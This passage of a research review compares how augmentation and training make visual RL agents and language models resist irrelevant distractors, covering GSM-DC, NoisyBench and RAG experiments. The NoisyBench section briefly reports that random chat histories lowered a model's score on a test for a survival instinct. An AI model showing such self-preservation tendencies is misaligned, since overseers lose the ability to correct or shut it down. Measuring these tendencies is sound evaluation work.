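Their detailed scores provide an indirect check of whether training on one family of alterations helps with the other. Averaged over all tasks and difficulty levels, SADA agents trained only on geometric alterations scored 705 on shifts and rotations, while agents trained on both geometric and photometric alterations scored 690. On colours and videos, agents trained only on photometric alterations scored 752, and those trained on both scored 658. Adding the other family therefore did not improve performance on either test. However, the agents trained on both had the same number of training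 steps, so they got less practice with each family.

The experiments of Grooten and colleagues test whether training with shifts in position protects agents against video backgrounds, a family of distractions held out of training. DrQ's shifts of up to four pixels raised the plain-scene score from SAC's 642 to 891, but on hard videos the two scored practically the same (179 against 175). The shifts made the agents much more competent without making them more resistant to videos. Larger shifts or rotations might have done more.

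In the other direction, training with overlays prepared MaDi very well for the easy videos, where it scored 863. It scored 459 on the Distracting Control Suite at a difficulty of 0.1, which also leaves the floor visible but adds camera movement and colour changes. SVEA's score fell from 845 to 363. Camera movement probably caused much of the drop, because colour changes did the least harm in Stone and colleagues' tests, although the different kinds of distraction also do more harm when combined. A test with camera movement alone would settle this. Still, the evidence suggests that little resistance carries over in either direction.

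Augmentation can also teach an agent to ignore something it needs. Agarwal and colleagues built a game in which the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random convolution had helped in an earlier version without the colours, but in this version it taught agents to disregard colour, which made them worse at jumping over red obstacles in new positions. Policy similarity embeddings did better because they represent two scenes as equivalent only when the right behaviour is the same.

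### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents often learn a world model, which predicts how an internal description of the scene will change after each action. If a distractor causes an error in the description of the first image, that error carries over into every later prediction. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on plain scenes and tested them with seven types of distraction, including changes of camera position. On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, two leading world-model agents, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, averaged 599 and 635. SVEA, a method from 2021, averaged 726, so newer agents are evidently not always more resistant to distraction.

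VIGOR averaged 778. In half of each training batch, the images are only shifted slightly, and in the other half they also have overlays. The model has to predict the same future from both halves, and its targets always come from images without overlays. When Park and colleagues applied overlays to the whole batch, performance dropped to 48% of VIGOR's. Selective augmentation is therefore still necessary, and this now applies to world models too.

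Park and colleagues report that VIGOR generalizes well when other augmentations replace the overlay, whereas MaDi collapsed under random convolution. Requiring consistent predictions may make the choice of augmentation less important, which would be a step towards general resistance to distraction. However, an average over seven distraction types can hide a weakness against one of them. The agents also scored much lower on Robosuite, a set of tasks for robot arms, where VIGOR averaged 132 and the next-best method 92.

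In *Dream to Generalize* (2025), all but one of the older methods used as baselines still did poorly on hard videos. Many researchers still rely on the same alterations. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), for example, uses overlays and random convolution.

There is less support for the idea that agents need augmentation, or clean scenes, to learn at all. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no image augmentation and had the highest average score among the methods it compared on the Distracting Control Suite. DreamerV3 and its predecessors learn by reconstructing the camera image, so they have to store the background in as much detail as the robot. Freed and colleagues' model instead learns to predict rewards and its own next internal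 state. A second network also predicts that state, using the full history of images, and training reduces its advantage over the model. The model therefore has to keep whatever helps these predictions, but it doesn't have to keep the background.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't force the model to discard anything, because a model that retains everything also makes good predictions. They limit how much the internal state can hold, so that irrelevant details take up space needed for useful ones. Their agents also coped with unseen distractors. But on robot-arm tasks in front of realistic indoor scenes, the method was not significantly better than a version of DreamerV3 with over three times as many parameters.

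Resistance to distraction can also come from a model trained on other images. *GIRL* (2026) guides its agent with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model whose summary of an image changes little with the background but a lot with the robot's posture. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) uses the robot's own actions instead. It trains the encoder to keep the parts of the image that follow a sequence of actions, assuming that the background moves independently. That assumption holds for a video playing behind the robot, but the robot's shadow also follows its actions, so the encoder would probably keep the shadow even if it were irrelevant.

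## Language models trained on arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts

An irrelevant number in an arithmetic problem looks just like a relevant one, and whether it matters depends only on what the question means. A simulated robot, by contrast, can often tell a background video from its own body by position and movement. Arithmetic problems are convenient for experiments because a program can generate thousands of them, control how many irrelevant facts each contains and check every line of the solution.

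### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test, which they called GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added to each a sentence that did not affect the answer. In one problem that asks for Jessica's age, the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The added sentences varied in whether they kept to the problem's topic, whether they mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in it, and whether their numbers were similar in size to those in the problem.

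OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model solved 95.0% of the original problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 72.4% of the altered ones. The researchers tried about 40 different added sentences per problem, and the model answered correctly every time for only 6 of the 100 problems. It solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

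Shi and colleagues changed the model's prompt, which contained one worked example about apples, rather than training the model. Adding "Liz has 4 peaches" to that example raised accuracy to 76.8%. Keeping the original example and telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%. The added sentence about peaches helped most when the irrelevant sentence in the problem was on-topic (from 63.1% to 70.2%) and a little when it was off-topic (from 80.7% to 82.7%), so some resistance carried over between kinds of sentence. The instruction helped without describing any particular distractor, which suggests that the model already had some general ability to disregard irrelevant facts but did not always use it.

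*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on problems with irrelevant quantities and, as a control, on clean problems. They then tested the models on problems with handwritten distractors. Averaged over the three models, training with distractors raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.1% on problems that need one operation, and from 21.4% to 28.5% on longer ones. However, it slightly lowered the largest model's accuracy on the one-operation problems.

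The test used the same family of distractions as training. The added quantities never shared a unit with the original ones, so a problem about rulers might also mention how full the drawer is. A model could do well by ignoring any number whose unit didn't match the rest of the problem, much as a robot can by ignoring any object of the wrong colour.

### Building a problem from a graph

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, wanted finer control over the number of distractors and the length of the solution. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, generates each problem in four steps:

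1. A program draws a dependency graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop.
2. It finds the solution path, which lists the quantities that the question requires, each after the ones it depends on.
3. It injects distractors by adding quantities that are off the path. These may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on them.
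4. It turns each quantity into a sentence with a template, shuffles the sentences and adds the question.

Here is a small problem of this kind:

> The cellar has as many palms as the courtyard has ferns and the lobby has palms together. The roof has twice as many ferns as the courtyard. The greenhouse has 3 ferns. The lobby has 4 palms. The courtyard has 1 more fern than the greenhouse. How many ferns does the roof have?

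Working backwards, the roof depends on the courtyard and the courtyard on the greenhouse, so the solution path is

greenhouse ferns → courtyard ferns → roof ferns

The palms in the lobby and the cellar are distractors. The solution steps are 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 2 × 4 = 8. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC uses only the remainder after division by 5, so it would record the answer as 3.

Yang and colleagues give a solution a path score of 1 if it includes every quantity on the path and no unnecessary ones, and 0 otherwise. The step score also requires correct arithmetic. A model that chooses the right three quantities but writes 2 × 4 = 4 gets 1 for the path and 0 for the steps. A model that also calculates the number of palms in the cellar, which is unnecessary, gets 0 for the path even if its final answer is right.

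Yang and colleagues first tested six existing models with five worked examples in the prompt. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered the step score of Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19% and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Both models are now outdated. Final-answer scores stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict answer format. Another possible reason is that many solutions contained unnecessary calculations that didn't affect the answer.

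They also fitted a power law in which the error rate grows in proportion to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. The five-step exponent doesn't fit the scores above. An error rate that starts at 57% and grows as m^0.49 would pass 100% by the fourth distractor, whereas the first and last scores imply an exponent of about 0.13. Distractors may well do more harm in longer problems, but the fitted law is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

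### Training with few or many distractors

For the training experiment, Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model with about one billion parameters. They trained five versions, each on 30,000 problems that took 2 to 15 steps. The example solutions contained only the quantities on the path. One version trained on clean problems, and the others on problems with light, medium, hard or mixed distractors. The tests included both familiar lengths and longer problems of 16 to 22 steps. These are the step scores:

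| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, clean | 2–15 steps, with distractors | Relative loss | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 56% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 4% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 5% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 5% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 6% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

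Training with distractors clearly worked on problems of familiar length. The model trained with hard distractors matched the model trained on clean problems when both were tested on clean problems, and scored more than twice as high on problems with distractors. The clean-trained model is a good control because it started from the same base model and trained on the same number of problems.

The control's 56% loss may overstate how badly distractors misled it. On familiar lengths, 59% of its solutions strayed from the path, while only about 5% followed the path and got the arithmetic wrong. In clean training, every quantity in the text is necessary, so calculating everything works. With distractors present, calculating everything fails the path score but can still lead to the right answer. Yang and colleagues report final answers only for the models they prompted, so it's unclear how often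 the control reached the right answer by a longer route.

In a separate comparison, the benefit of training with distractors nearly disappeared as problems got longer. On 16-step problems with distractors, the control scored 22.0% and a version trained with distractors scored 33.3%. The scores were 13.7% and 15.0% at 19 steps, and 6.0% and 6.3% at 22 steps.

### Difficulty and variety

Hard training beat mixed training in every comparison, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of distractors matters more than their variety. If that is true in general, designers should look for the most harmful distractor rather than collect many kinds. But that would be surprising, because in the experiments with images, a broad range of distortions helped more than a single strong one.

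However, the difficulty levels differ only in how many irrelevant quantities a problem contains. For two-step problems, light means 0 to 2, medium 3 or 4, and hard 5 or more. One published hard two-step problem has 14 irrelevant sentences and 2 relevant ones. "Hard" therefore refers to the number of irrelevant quantities, unlike in "hard negatives". The distractors at every level come from the same generator and templates, so they form a single family.

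Mixed training combined these levels, so it varied the number of distractors but not their kind. It also contained fewer distractors on average than hard training. For this model, training with many distractors of one kind worked better than training with a range from few to many. The comparison doesn't test whether difficulty or variety in the kind of distractor matters more for general resistance, because that would require several kinds.

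The version trained on hard distractors scored higher mostly because it was better at the problems, with or without distractors. On familiar lengths, all four versions trained with distractors lost 4% to 6% of their clean scores, and the light version lost the least. Against hard distractors alone, the version trained on them lost 7%, and the other three lost 9% to 10%. The difference in resistance may be real, but it is small enough to be chance.

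The light version's clean score was about 15 points lower than that of the version trained without distractors. This is puzzling because its training problems of 11 to 15 steps contained no distractors, and those of 3 to 10 steps contained at most one. So few extra sentences are unlikely to have caused the difference. The training sets may have differed in some other way, or the results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. Either explanation would also weaken the case for hard distractors.

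Yang and colleagues call the longer tests "out of distribution", but the term refers only to the number of steps. These tests used few distractors, all from the trained family. At 16 to 21 steps, the light level has no distractors, the medium level has one and the hard level has two or more. The longer problems therefore mainly test whether the model can carry out a longer calculation, and they do not test its resistance to a new family of distractors.

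In an earlier study, *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch to answer questions about coloured letters on a grid, such as whether a red "a" was present. Training scenes had 1 to 5 distractors and test scenes had up to 40. Two designs with cross-attention, in which the representation of the question selects information from the scene, performed very well with the extra letters. No design could handle questions with a more complex structure than those in training. A network can thus do well with many more distractors than it trained with and still fail on longer tasks, so length and distraction need separate tests, and a low score on long problems is weak evidence about distraction.

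### Choosing steps with a scoring model

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve the solutions at test time. They trained a second model, called a process reward model, to evaluate partial solutions. Its training data came from solutions to 6,000 problems. A program found the first mistake in each solution and labelled the steps before it as good and the rest as bad. Defining an unnecessary quantity counted as a mistake.

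The first model generates several versions of the next step, the scoring model rates them, and the search continues from only the best. This repeats until the solution is complete.

On longer problems with distractors, the version trained on medium distractors improved from 7.2% to 13.5%, the largest gain at 6.29 percentage points. The version trained on hard distractors improved from 18.6% to 24.2%. On problems of familiar length, the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 points.

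The search helped the version trained on clean problems least, raising its score on familiar lengths from 35.9% to 36.4%. Distractors had lowered that score by 46 points, so the search failed as an alternative to training with distractors. This may be because the search can choose only among steps the first model generates, and a model that tends to calculate everything may never generate a step that skips a quantity. The scoring model was also trained on problems from the same generator, so even a large gain wouldn't have shown resistance to a new family of distractors.

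### Marking the irrelevant numbers

*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) instead has models write each solution as a graph and label each quantity as relevant or a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. The tests used school problems in Bangla with three kinds of distractor: quantities that belong to someone or something else, irrelevant properties such as the weight of objects to be counted, and events with no effect, such as a planned purchase that somebody cancelled.

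They trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, first with SFT and then with GRPO. They did not add distractors to the training problems, although some contained irrelevant quantities anyway, on average 0.21 per problem against 2.7 in the altered tests. The version with 12 billion parameters had these results on two sets of problems:

| Method | MGSM, clean | MGSM, distractors | Relative loss | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, distractors | Relative loss |
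|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, no extra training | 76.8% | 54.3% | 29% | 72.3% | 48.7% | 33% |
| Graph, no extra training | 60.4% | 47.7% | 21% | 74.2% | 61.1% | 18% |
| Graph, after training | 78.4% | 64.0% | 18% | 78.8% | 66.8% | 15% |

Al Nazi and colleagues emphasize that resistance emerged without training on added distractors. The table shows that it came mostly from the graph format, since even before extra training the model had a much lower relative loss when it wrote graphs. Training mainly improved its accuracy. The labels also helped. After SFT with labels, the model scored 65.4% on MSVAMP with distractors, compared with 60.4% after SFT without labels, while the clean scores were almost equal.

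These three kinds of distractor would allow the test that GSM-DC lacks. An experimenter could train one model on two kinds and another on all three, with the same total number of distractors, and compare both models on the kind the first never saw. Quantities that belong to somebody else did the most harm, so holding out that kind would make the test demanding.

### Newer models and ambiguous distractors

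Models that reason at length before answering are generally less distractible. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) filled up to 90% of a model's available input with encyclopedia pages, financial reports and news articles. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave 62.5% fewer correct answers than with the plain question, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave 3.6% fewer. GPT-4o did just as well as with the plain question when the problem instead included a few details that didn't affect the answer. This suggests that a model can resist one family of distractions and still be severely vulnerable to another, though each test had only 56 problems and the documents were much longer than the details.

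Models that reason at length are still distracted. Qwen3 reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 14 to 20 points in the Bangla tests. *Lost in the Noise* reports that a small Qwen3 reasoning model attended far more to misleading additions in arithmetic problems when it got the problems wrong than when it got them right. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Adaptive Distraction* that distractors from fixed templates have limited effect on recent models, so they use a search guided by the model's behaviour to find more harmful ones. A high score on GSM-IC today would therefore be weak evidence of general resistance to distraction.

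Some of the errors blamed on distraction in earlier tests were probably reasonable readings of unclear questions. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when problems included a supposedly irrelevant clause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so the researchers had a model write 945 new ones, and scores again dropped sharply. They then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

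One rejected clause stated that 3 of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total. An accepted clause stated that 4 of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. With 117 questions, a real drop in accuracy of a few percentage points could go unnoticed, and the filter may have removed some of the most tempting distractors along with the ambiguous ones. Still, GPT-4o also did well on the filtered set, so its earlier failures were at least partly due to flaws in the test.

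Ambiguous clauses also cause problems in training, because a model that learned to ignore the correction about the baskets would discard information it might need.

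## Language models trained with irrelevant documents and chat histories

School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts unless a researcher adds them, but everyday software fills a model's input with irrelevant text all the time. A search returns a document about the wrong person, or an old conversation about recipes is still in the input when the user asks about taxes. Much of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents before the model answers:

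1. A retriever, which is a fast search program, compares the question q with a large collection of passages and picks the closest ones.
2. Often a slower program, the reranker, scores these again and keeps the best few.
3. The language model receives the question and the chosen passages D and writes an answer a, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, write the probability of the answer as

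P(a | q, D) = Π_t P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}, q, D)

D appears in every factor, so an irrelevant passage can influence every token of the answer.

Better retrieval doesn't remove the problem. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models one irrelevant passage at a time and told them to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it didn't contain the answer. They define the distracting effect of a passage p as

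DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highly were more distracting than lower-ranked ones, and adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. In one example, a small model, Falcon-3-3B, was asked which film contains the song "On the Road Again". It received a useful passage naming *Honeysuckle Rose* and another mentioning the mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and it gave the wrong film. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding a strongly distracting passage to the useful one lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 73.9%, while a weakly distracting one lowered it only to 80.1%.

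### Losses from documents, chats and hard negatives

*Lost in the Noise* introduced the test set NoisyBench in January 2026. Its 11 datasets test answering from documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment, which here includes social bias and signs of a survival instinct. Each of its 2,766 questions comes in four versions: clean, with 100 random documents, with 20 random chat histories, or with a hard negative. The document datasets already had hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the other datasets. The distractors come before the question, and most are over 12,000 tokens long.

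| Model | Clean score | Loss with random documents | Loss with random chats | Loss with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 9% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 25% | 18% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 8% | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 15% | 16% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 23% | 20% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64% | 29% | 81% |

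Hard negatives did the most harm to every model. The scores are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest of the 11 results, so they exaggerate the losses in the last row. Hard negatives cut that row's model from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use dataset, which alone sharply lowers its harmonic mean. Its ordinary average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative loss of 45% rather than 81%.

Some of the loss may come from the length of the input, since there was no version with neutral filler. But content clearly matters too, because mixing all three families of distractors did more harm than any single family at the same total length. Models also wrote longer reasoning and got more answers wrong as the distractor became more similar to the question. Larger Qwen3 models were more resistant to distractors, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters performed almost the same. Giving models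 tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered their scores when distractors were present.

Some of the hard negatives may be relevant. A language model checked whether they contained the answer or changed the question, and the researchers removed only 2.7% of the data. By contrast, a strict check of the arithmetic tests with added clauses rejected most of them.

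*Lost in the Noise* also claims that random text alone can make models misaligned, citing a drop in Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a social bias test from 94.0% to 60.5%. But that drop came from hard negatives, and the model still scored 90.0% with random documents. Random chats did have a large effect on the test for a survival instinct, lowering the model's score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

Earlier research found random text less harmful. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that off-topic passages affected capable models comparatively little, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites a finding that some off-topic documents even help. Those experiments used short passages, which may explain why the text did less harm.

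All seven models in the table date from 2025 and are no longer current. The newer results come from logic puzzles with irrelevant statements rather than from long documents. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding up to 20 distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 less than that of most other models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while the older DeepSeek-R1-14B solved 65% with 64 such rules. Newer models may also lose less accuracy on NoisyBench, but irrelevant rules are a much milder distraction than 100 documents.

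### Prompting, fine-tuning and two kinds of reward

To train models to resist these distractors, the same researchers built NoisyInstruct, a dataset of questions in mathematics, coding, science, conversation and other areas. Each question comes alone, with a distractor, with a hint, or with both. A hint is useful background that doesn't state the answer.

They compared four remedies. The first was a prompt designed to help models find information in long inputs. The second was SFT on example outputs that contained both the answer and the useful reference. The third was GRPO with a reward for a correct, properly formatted answer. The fourth added a "rationale-aware reward" for restating the useful information, copied or paraphrased, in a marked part of the model's reasoning. A judge model compares that part with the known reference and scores it 1 or 0.

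Suppose one rollout finds the useful passage and answers correctly, a second follows a distractor but guesses correctly, and a third fails completely. With a reward for the answer alone, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so training encourages the lucky guess as much as the sound answer. Adding the extra reward, which only the first rollout earns, changes the totals to 2, 1 and 0 and the advantages to +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training no longer encourages the lucky guess.

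For Qwen3-4B, the harmonic means over the 11 datasets were:

| Remedy | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| SFT | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, answer only | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, answer and useful passage | 44.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The 44.7 is recalculated from the 11 published scores because the printed average doesn't match them. Prompting and three methods that refine the prompt or keep notes for the model made little difference. GRPO helped. The extra reward helped a little more, and during training it also reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained much less. With hard negatives, its score rose from 41.6 to 42.3 with the answer reward alone and to 44.4 with both rewards.

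The untrained scores in the training comparison don't match the benchmark's main results, which supposedly include the same Qwen3-4B model. In the main results, it scores 45.2 with random documents, 46.5 with random chats and 32.7 with hard negatives. On a 2025 mathematics competition with random documents, it scores 60.0 in the main results and 18.7 in the training comparison. *Lost in the Noise* doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the two sets of tests must have differed in some way. The best trained model only about matches the higher of the two untrained scores with random documents and hard negatives, and falls short of it with random chats. GRPO may therefore have partly corrected whatever lowered the untrained scores in the training comparison.

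The study also lacks a control trained on the same questions without distractors. On the mathematics competition, GRPO with the answer reward raised Qwen3-4B's score by about 9 points with random documents, 9 with random chats and 13 with hard negatives. Practice at mathematics could explain much of those gains.

### Why supervised fine-tuning lowered most scores

SFT lowered the score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor family. *Lost in the Noise* attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it learns from new examples. For instance, imitating answers written in another style can weaken a model's ability to reason well at length. GRPO instead trains the model on its own attempts and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO runs, so each update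 could change the model more.

Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, give more direct evidence that the form of the example answers matters. They used SFT to train models on about 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved documents and usually a very short answer. This improved accuracy on similar questions, but on questions that call for long answers it lowered accuracy from 52% to 42% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 61% to 49% for Llama-3-8B. They then had another model, Mistral-7B, write fuller example answers from the same documents. Training on these instead raised accuracy on long-answer questions to 61% and 67%, so the short answers, rather than SFT itself, had evidently caused the drop.

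The one exception in *Lost in the Noise* was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, where SFT raised the harmonic mean from 6.3 to 14.7. With random documents, SFT raised this model's ordinary average from 36.2 to 41.3, but its harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9 because one tool-use score fell from 1.7 to 1.1. SFT did harm the two Qwen models, lowering their scores on nearly every dataset.

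### The same three families in training and testing

The improvement from GRPO is an in-family result. NoisyInstruct and NoisyBench contain the same three families of distractor, taken from different sources:

| Family | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
| Random chats | Nvidia's Nemotron collection | WildChat |
| Hard negatives | Written by a language model | Written by the same procedure, or already in the dataset |

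The training and test sources also overlap somewhat, since the conversations in Nvidia's collection come partly from WildChat, according to the sources that *Lost in the Noise* lists. The researchers found no chat that appeared in both sets. They measured the similarity between training and test distractors at 15% for documents, 17% for chats and 31% for hard negatives, low enough that the models are unlikely to have memorized the test distractors. But chats about completely different subjects still look like chats, so the test doesn't measure resistance to a held-out family of distractors.

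The existing data would allow a better test, like the one suggested for the Bangla problems, that trains a model without hard negatives and then tests it on them.

### Twenty documents, or no reranking

Misrahi and colleagues did test models on changes that were absent from training. In an additional experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, they replaced the least relevant retrieved documents with random ones during training. They then tested the model under three conditions:

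- random documents in place of four of the five retrieved ones
- no reranking, so that the retriever's first choices went straight to the model
- 20 retrieved documents instead of five

The first condition matches the distractors in training, and the other two change the retrieved text in other ways. On general-knowledge questions, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Loss with random documents | Loss without reranking | Loss with 20 documents |
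|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Short answers | 65% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Short answers, distractors | 61% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Fuller answers | 64% | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Fuller answers, distractors | 60% | 2% | 6% | 9% |

Training with distractors reduced the relative loss from random documents by 11 percentage points with either kind of example answer. Its effect on the losses from the other two changes ranged from a 3-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Results were similar for questions about biomedicine, finance and technical support, where training with distractors reduced the relative loss from random documents by 7 or 11 points and its effect on the other losses ranged from a 3-point improvement to a 5-point deterioration.

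Training with distractors also lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of it that remains in each condition gives a rough score. With short answers, the model trained with distractors scores about 57% among random documents, compared with 54% for the model trained without them. It scores lower than the other model without reranking (58% against 60%) and with 20 documents (60% against 62%). Training with distractors therefore helped only with random documents, the kind of noise used in training, and the same was true with fuller answers.

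The untrained model was among the most resistant to distraction: distractors reduced its performance by at most 4%. Ordinary SFT made it more accurate but easier to distract, and adding distractors to the training data mostly restored its resistance.

These are imperfect tests of a held-out family of distractions. Skipping the reranker can add irrelevant documents, but it can also remove the useful one, and resistance to distraction doesn't help if the answer is missing. A list of 20 documents may also contain extra useful ones. Models trained without distractors lost only 5% to 7%, which left little room for improvement.

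### Passages of another kind

Amiraz and colleagues come closer to the test that NoisyBench lacks. They trained two Llama models with SFT on 800 questions, each with five passages. One training set used the retriever's top results. Another used especially distracting passages, chosen from ordinary retrieval, a retriever that steers away from the answer, and passages that a language model had written. The written ones discussed a related topic, imagined a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer or suggested one tentatively. In this hard set, half of the questions had no useful passage. Accuracy on new questions from the same dataset was:

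| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary passages | Llama-3.2-3B, hard passages | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary passages | Llama-3.1-8B, hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary passages | 50.4% | 31.3% | 54.9% | 39.1% |
| Hard passages | 46.7% | 39.2% | 51.8% | 47.6% |

Training the larger model on ordinary passages raised its accuracy on hard ones by 8.1 points, about half of the 16.6 points it gained from training on hard passages. The smaller model gained only 0.4 points from ordinary passages, compared with 8.3 from hard ones. Both models were also tested on hard passages from TriviaQA and PopQA, two datasets absent from training. Training on ordinary passages gave the larger model 57% of the gain from training on hard passages on TriviaQA and 73% on PopQA, while the smaller model got 0% and 28%. Model size seems to affect how much of the benefit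 carries over to hard passages, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The figures probably overstate transfer between families. Retrieval with reranking supplied the most distracting passage for a large share of questions, so the hard set included many retrieved passages. The untrained models are also not a proper control, because a model fine-tuned with only useful passages might have gained several points by learning the expected form of answer.

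Ding and colleagues ran a comparison with nearly that control. They trained each model with one kind of document and tested every model with the top five retrieved passages. The "golden" version trained on passages that contained the answer whenever the retriever had found one. Another version trained on irrelevant passages retrieved for a different question. For Llama-3-8B, the average share of exactly correct answers on four datasets was 46.0% after golden training, 45.9% after training on irrelevant passages, and 49.2% after training on the top retrieved passage, whether or not it was useful. For the older Llama-2-7B, the figures were 39.3%, 39.8% and 41.7%.

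Training with search results thus helped the model handle ordinary search results, while training with completely irrelevant passages gave almost no advantage. The irrelevant version also had no useful passages, though, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Ding and colleagues also found that the choice of training method mattered less for stronger models. The gap between the best and worst methods was 11.1 points for Llama-2-7B and 7.8 for Llama-3-8B. Both models are old, so the choice may matter even less for current ones.

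### Learning to ignore useful passages

A model that often meets useless passages might learn to ignore passages altogether. Suppose it answers correctly from memory with probability m, from a useful passage with probability u, and among distractors alone with probability d. If a share s of the training questions come with a useful passage, a model that always follows the passages gets

s·u + (1 − s)·d

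right, and one that always ignores them gets m. With u = 0.9, d = 0.1 and m = 0.5, following the passages scores 0.74 when s is 0.8 but only 0.42 when s is 0.4. Ignoring everything is then the better of the two simple rules. A model that can tell useful passages from useless ones would do better still, at 0.66 for s = 0.4, but it has to learn a harder skill.

The results of Amiraz and colleagues fit this account. Judging by their test scores, about four in five questions in the ordinary sets had a useful passage, compared with half in the hard sets. When the larger model was given ordinary passages that included a useful one, it scored 66.9% after ordinary training and 61.1% after hard training. When none was useful, it scored 10.0% after ordinary training and 16.7% after hard training. Hard training had apparently made the model rely more on memory, but it still used the passages. When hard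 passages included a useful one, it scored 57.6% after hard training and 54.7% after ordinary training.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on many questions a model can already answer makes it rely more on memory, because it can reduce its training loss without reading the documents. The proposed remedy is to include documents that contradict what the model remembers and reward it for following them. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead trains a model to fall back on memory when the documents are wrong. Its method generates answers with and without documents, and increases the probability of a correct remembered answer when the documents are present. In one test with false documents, the trained model answered 37.3% of questions correctly, compared with 19.7% after ordinary GRPO. The untrained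 model scored 25.8% without any documents.

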